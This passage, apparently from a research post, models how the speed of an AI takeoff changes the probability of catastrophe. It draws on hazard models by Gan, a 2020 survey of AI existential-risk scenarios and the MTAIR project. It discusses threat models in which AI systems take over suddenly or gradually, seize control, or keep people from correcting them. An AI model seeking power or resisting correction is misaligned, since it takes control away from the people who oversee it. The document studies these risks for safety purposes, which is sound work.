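| 0.172 | 53% | 43% | 31% |

A longer takeoff is more dangerous in the first two rows and less dangerous in the last two. In the second row, people learn, but too slowly to make up for the extra exposure. So anyone who claims that a gradual takeoff is safer needs to believe that people will learn fast enough to make up for it.

As a takeoff gets shorter, *H* approaches *k*, because there is no time for state hazard to build up or for anyone to learn. As it gets longer, *H* approaches *h*/σ. A very slow takeoff is therefore safer than a very fast one if σ is greater than *h*/*k*, which is about 0.056 here. But slowing a nearly instant takeoff by a few months reduces the danger only if σ is more than twice that, about 0.111. Between these two values, the risk rises at first as takeoff slows, then falls below where it started if takeoff is slow enough. Gan's value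 of 0.086 lies in that range, so the probability rises from 59 per cent for a nearly instant takeoff to 61 per cent for a six-month one, then falls to 53 per cent for a five-year one.

The balance also depends on the kind of danger. With no step hazard, slowing down adds risk even when people learn quickly. If *k* is zero and the other values in the third row stay the same, the chance of catastrophe is 21 per cent for a six-month takeoff and 44 per cent for a 60-month one. People who think the main danger is having AI in use will therefore want a fast takeoff, while those who think it comes from building stronger AI will want a slow one. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, derives the same result for constant state hazard.

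The simple case probably understates the danger of very fast takeoffs. It assumes that step hazard depends only on how far capability advances, so it treats a takeoff lasting a day as no more dangerous than one lasting 18 months. But the argument about correction cycles suggests that a step taken after six months of testing may be safer than the same step taken in a week. Safety knowledge accounts for part of this benefit, but only for later systems.

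### When in the takeoff the danger comes

Gan puts most of the danger near the end of the takeoff, whereas the simple case spreads it evenly. In his main scenario, AI companies working at full speed complete the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Because AI speeds up AI research, the first half of the capability gain takes about 15 months and the second half takes about three. Three-quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in those last three months. The hazard rises from about 0.005 a month at the start to 1.2 a month at the end, even after allowing for what people have learned.

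A slower takeoff reduces the risk far more if the danger comes at the end than if it is spread evenly. With the danger at the end, Gan calculates that a common rule stretching all the companies' takeoff to 69 months would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 4.1 per cent, even with the same share of computing power going to safety research. In the simple case, where the danger is spread evenly, going from 18 months to 60 lowered the probability only from 60 to 53 per cent. At Gan's rate of learning, safety knowledge reduces hazards to 21 per cent of their original level after 18 months and to 0.6 per cent after 60. People therefore face nearly all of the late danger with the full benefit of what they have learned, whereas much of the evenly spread danger comes before they have learned anything.

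The danger of being overpowered seems more likely to come late in the takeoff, since weak systems can't take control of the world. Late danger makes extra time look valuable, but it also makes it harder to be sure that people are learning the right things, because lessons from systems that can't take over may not work on those that can. This is the worry about first critical tries. If only half the safety knowledge carried over, 18 months of learning would reduce the final hazard to 46 per cent of its original level instead of 21 per cent.

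The value of extra time also depends on when people get it. In Gan's scenario, the state hazard at the start is 0.00235 a month, so pausing for a month adds a risk of about 0.2 per cent. Just before the end, the state hazard is about 0.6 a month, and a month's pause would carry a risk of about 44 per cent. Two takeoffs of equal length could therefore have very different consequences, depending on whether the slow part comes first or last.

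The model also implies a minimum length for a safe takeoff. Gan considers limiting the hazard, summed over three companies, to about 0.049 a month. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final AI would be about 57 times that, so people would have to halve it 5.8 times. Even if companies put all their computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so a takeoff shorter than about 17 months could not meet the limit. If safety research were half as productive, the minimum would be about 34 months.

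Two takeoffs of the same speed can have quite different risks, depending on how companies use their computing power. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, works out what would happen in an 18-month takeoff if companies moved computing power from their customers to safety research, mostly early on. Every advance in capability would arrive on the same date as before, but the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent in a version of the scenario with a lower starting risk.

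### How far to trust the numbers

Gan took his main inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes them as judgements rather than estimates. Other forecasts are much lower than his starting point of 75 per cent. Gan mentions a 2022 forecast by the group Samotsvety, which gave a 25 per cent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent. These figures cover different outcomes and periods, so they don't directly contradict his starting point, but they show how much his result depends on it.

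Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Gan started from the AI Futures Project's opinion that a system of government limits on risk would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent. He represented that system as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff and calculated how productive safety research would have to be for the pause to have that effect. In the resulting model, a year of safety research multiplies the hazard after the pause by 0.36, reducing it from 1.386 to 0.493. The pause itself adds 0.018, and the total of 0.511 corresponds to a 40 per cent probability of catastrophe. The model is useful for exploring what follows from the opinion, but citing its results as evidence that delay works would be circular, because the model assumes that delay works.

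It also simplifies several things that would affect how much a slower takeoff helps. Gan lists three such assumptions: companies obey the rules, they acquire chips at the same rate whatever the rules are, and a fixed deadline stands in for foreign rivals. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a rival country that keeps racing. With that rival included, some rules that reduce the leading country's risk increase the total risk, because they delay the leader late in the takeoff and the rival can catch up when AI is already very capable. Slowing the takeoff in one country therefore doesn't necessarily make it safer for the world.

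The model also omits the possibility that people may lose the ability to correct AI as they delegate more to it. It assumes that more time brings more safety knowledge, which can only help. A simple way to include the opposite effect is to suppose that delegation weakens people's protection by δ each month, so that protection grows at σ − δ. If σ is 0.086 and δ is 0.043, the second row of the table applies, and the 60-month takeoff becomes more dangerous than the 6-month one. If δ is also 0.086, the first row applies, and the 60-month takeoff ends in catastrophe 98 per cent of the time. Delegation probably wouldn't weaken protection at a constant rate, since closing the last training programme matters more than closing the first. But in this example, losses that offset about a third of learning would be enough to cancel the advantage of a slow takeoff, because they would bring σ − δ down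 to 0.056.

Discontinuity has no separate role in the model either. An 18-month takeoff has the same modeled risk whether or not people expected it, although surprised governments would presumably waste some of that time.

### How researchers have divided the danger

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, most of them at leading organisations and some independent, and 75 replied. Respondents were asked to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide 100 per cent between five scenarios and "other", according to how likely they found each. The table gives the average answers, with war and misuse combined.

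| What happened | Course of AI progress | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| One system rapidly became superintelligent and took over | Sudden | 16% |
| Systems that sought influence spread through society and then seized control | Gradual | 16% |
| Systems optimised flawed measures until people lost control | Gradual | 18% |
| War or misuse of AI | Either | 26% |
| Something else | Mixed | 25% |

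The two gradual takeovers are the two parts of Christiano's "What failure looks like". These researchers gave the two together about twice the probability of the sudden one. So even in 2020, when large language models were new and the sudden takeover was the better-known story, they didn't think most of the danger depended on it. But some of the "something else" answers were variations on the first three scenarios. Leaving out war and misuse, the sudden scenario's share is about 21 per cent if none of the "something else" answers involved a sudden takeover, and about 55 per cent if all of them did.

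The survey is six years old. Its respondents had chosen to work on these problems, and most already took the danger seriously. More recent surveys that measured only a total probability, such as those with medians of 5 to 10 per cent, can't be used to update this comparison.

The answers also don't show how much difference the respondents thought speed made. Suppose a third of failures occur in fast takeoffs, roughly the share among the survey's three takeover scenarios, and apply this to Carlsmith's 40 per cent. If the chance of a fast takeoff is 30 per cent, people fail in 44 per cent of fast takeoffs and 38 per cent of gradual ones. If the chance is only 15 per cent, they fail in 89 per cent of fast takeoffs and 31 per cent of gradual ones. A researcher who thought speed barely mattered and one who thought it nearly tripled the danger could therefore have given the same answers. To distinguish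 them, the survey would also have needed a question about how likely a fast takeoff was. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* aimed only to find out what the respondents thought had gone wrong.

Gradual takeoff scenarios can also leave people very different amounts of time. In the second scenario, AI systems only need enough power to stop people from taking back control. In the third, they must also keep detailed measures of the world looking good while they gain power, which takes greater ability. The point of no return therefore probably comes earlier in the second scenario, even if AI improves at the same pace in both.

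The number of AI systems in control doesn't depend on takeoff speed. Kokotajlo's scenario is gradual but ends with one dominant developer, while the fastest version of Critch's ends with many automated organisations. If people can correct one rogue system more easily than a whole economy of them, a sudden takeover by one system could in principle be easier to stop than a gradual takeover by thousands, but people would probably have little time to stop it.

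### Fixing AI beforehand or along the way

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes one attempt to put the whole argument into a single model, building on an earlier diagram of the main disagreements by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. According to *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, the model is a network in which each node is a hypothesis, the links show how the hypotheses affect one another, and the outputs are the likelihoods of various kinds of failure. Users can enter their own probabilities and see the resulting likelihoods.

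*Modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence* separates two ways people might end up with AI that does what they want. They could work out how to align it before they build it, or they could build it first and correct its faults as they appear. In the paper's model, takeoff speed matters mostly for the second route, labeled "Correct course as we go". Success there also depends on whether the AI lets people correct it. The model treats success by the first route as mainly the result of earlier research.

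This helps explain why people who agree about takeoff speed can disagree about how much it matters. Suppose that, if people haven't solved alignment before takeoff, they correct AI in 20 per cent of fast takeoffs and 60 per cent of gradual ones. If they have a 10 per cent chance of solving it beforehand, they fail in 72 per cent of fast takeoffs and 36 per cent of gradual ones. If that chance is 90 per cent, they fail in 8 per cent of fast takeoffs and 4 per cent of gradual ones. A fast takeoff doubles the risk of failure in both cases, but it adds 36 percentage points in the first and only 4 in the second.

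The two routes partly overlap. A method that worked on every AI system in the laboratory might fail on a stronger one, and people would then need time to fix it. A gradual takeoff also gives researchers more chances to develop a method while AI is still weak, which could count as solving the problem in advance. Separating the routes in the model is still useful because it shows that speed matters less to someone who expects researchers to succeed early.

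Models like this one mostly record people's opinions about the links. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* instead simulates the contest between capability and oversight, as a proof of concept for part of an early warning system. EleutherAI knew of no earlier quantitative treatment of that contest. A working warning system would be more useful than a single probability for each kind of takeoff, because people could update it as they learned how fast oversight was improving. But like Gan's model, it would require measuring how much protection a month of safety work provides, and that measurement is still missing.

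### Whether gradual disempowerment counts

All these estimates depend on what counts as being overpowered. Carlsmith counts only scenarios that centre on misaligned power-seeking. The catastrophe Gan considers is a loss of control that he attributes to misalignment. So neither estimate includes gradual disempowerment by AI systems that do as their owners ask.

Leaving out cases where people permanently lose control in a gradual takeoff without any AI seeking power increases the share of the danger that comes from fast takeoffs. In the first split of Carlsmith's estimate, fast takeoffs contribute about 3.1 of the 5.1 percentage points, or 60 per cent. If we add an invented 3 per cent chance of the omitted cases, the total rises to 8.1 per cent and the fast share falls to 38 per cent, even though the risk from fast takeoffs is the same. So in this example, fast takeoffs account for most of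 the danger only if the definition excludes those cases.

There are good reasons to count at least some of these cases. If automated companies and governments make all the important decisions and nobody can take that power back, people are in the same position as if the systems had seized it. They chose each step without choosing the result. Carlsmith himself says that sharing power with AI may eventually be right, as long as humanity chooses it deliberately and with full knowledge of what it is doing. A series of business decisions, each made to keep up with a competitor, doesn't meet that standard.

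Some outcomes of gradual disempowerment don't count as AI overpowering humanity. If a few owners keep command of AI systems that do all the work, most people have lost their power to other people, which may be just as bad for them but isn't an AI takeover. The collapse in Kasirzadeh's scenario doesn't count either, nor does delegation that people could still reverse. How much gradual disempowerment adds to the probability of an AI takeover depends on how often it would end in one of these ways instead, and none of the surveys or models separates these outcomes.

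A clearer estimate would give two totals, one for AI systems that seek power and one for AI systems that end up with power by any route. The second would need to cover a longer period. Gan assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does, for example because AI that is still under control can help align its successors. But people could keep delegating to AI for decades afterwards. If they had a 0.1 per cent chance each month of permanently losing control in this way, the risk over 30 years would be about 30 per cent. Much of that risk would come after the takeoff, whether the takeoff lasted one year or ten, so including it would make takeoff speed account for a smaller share of the total danger.
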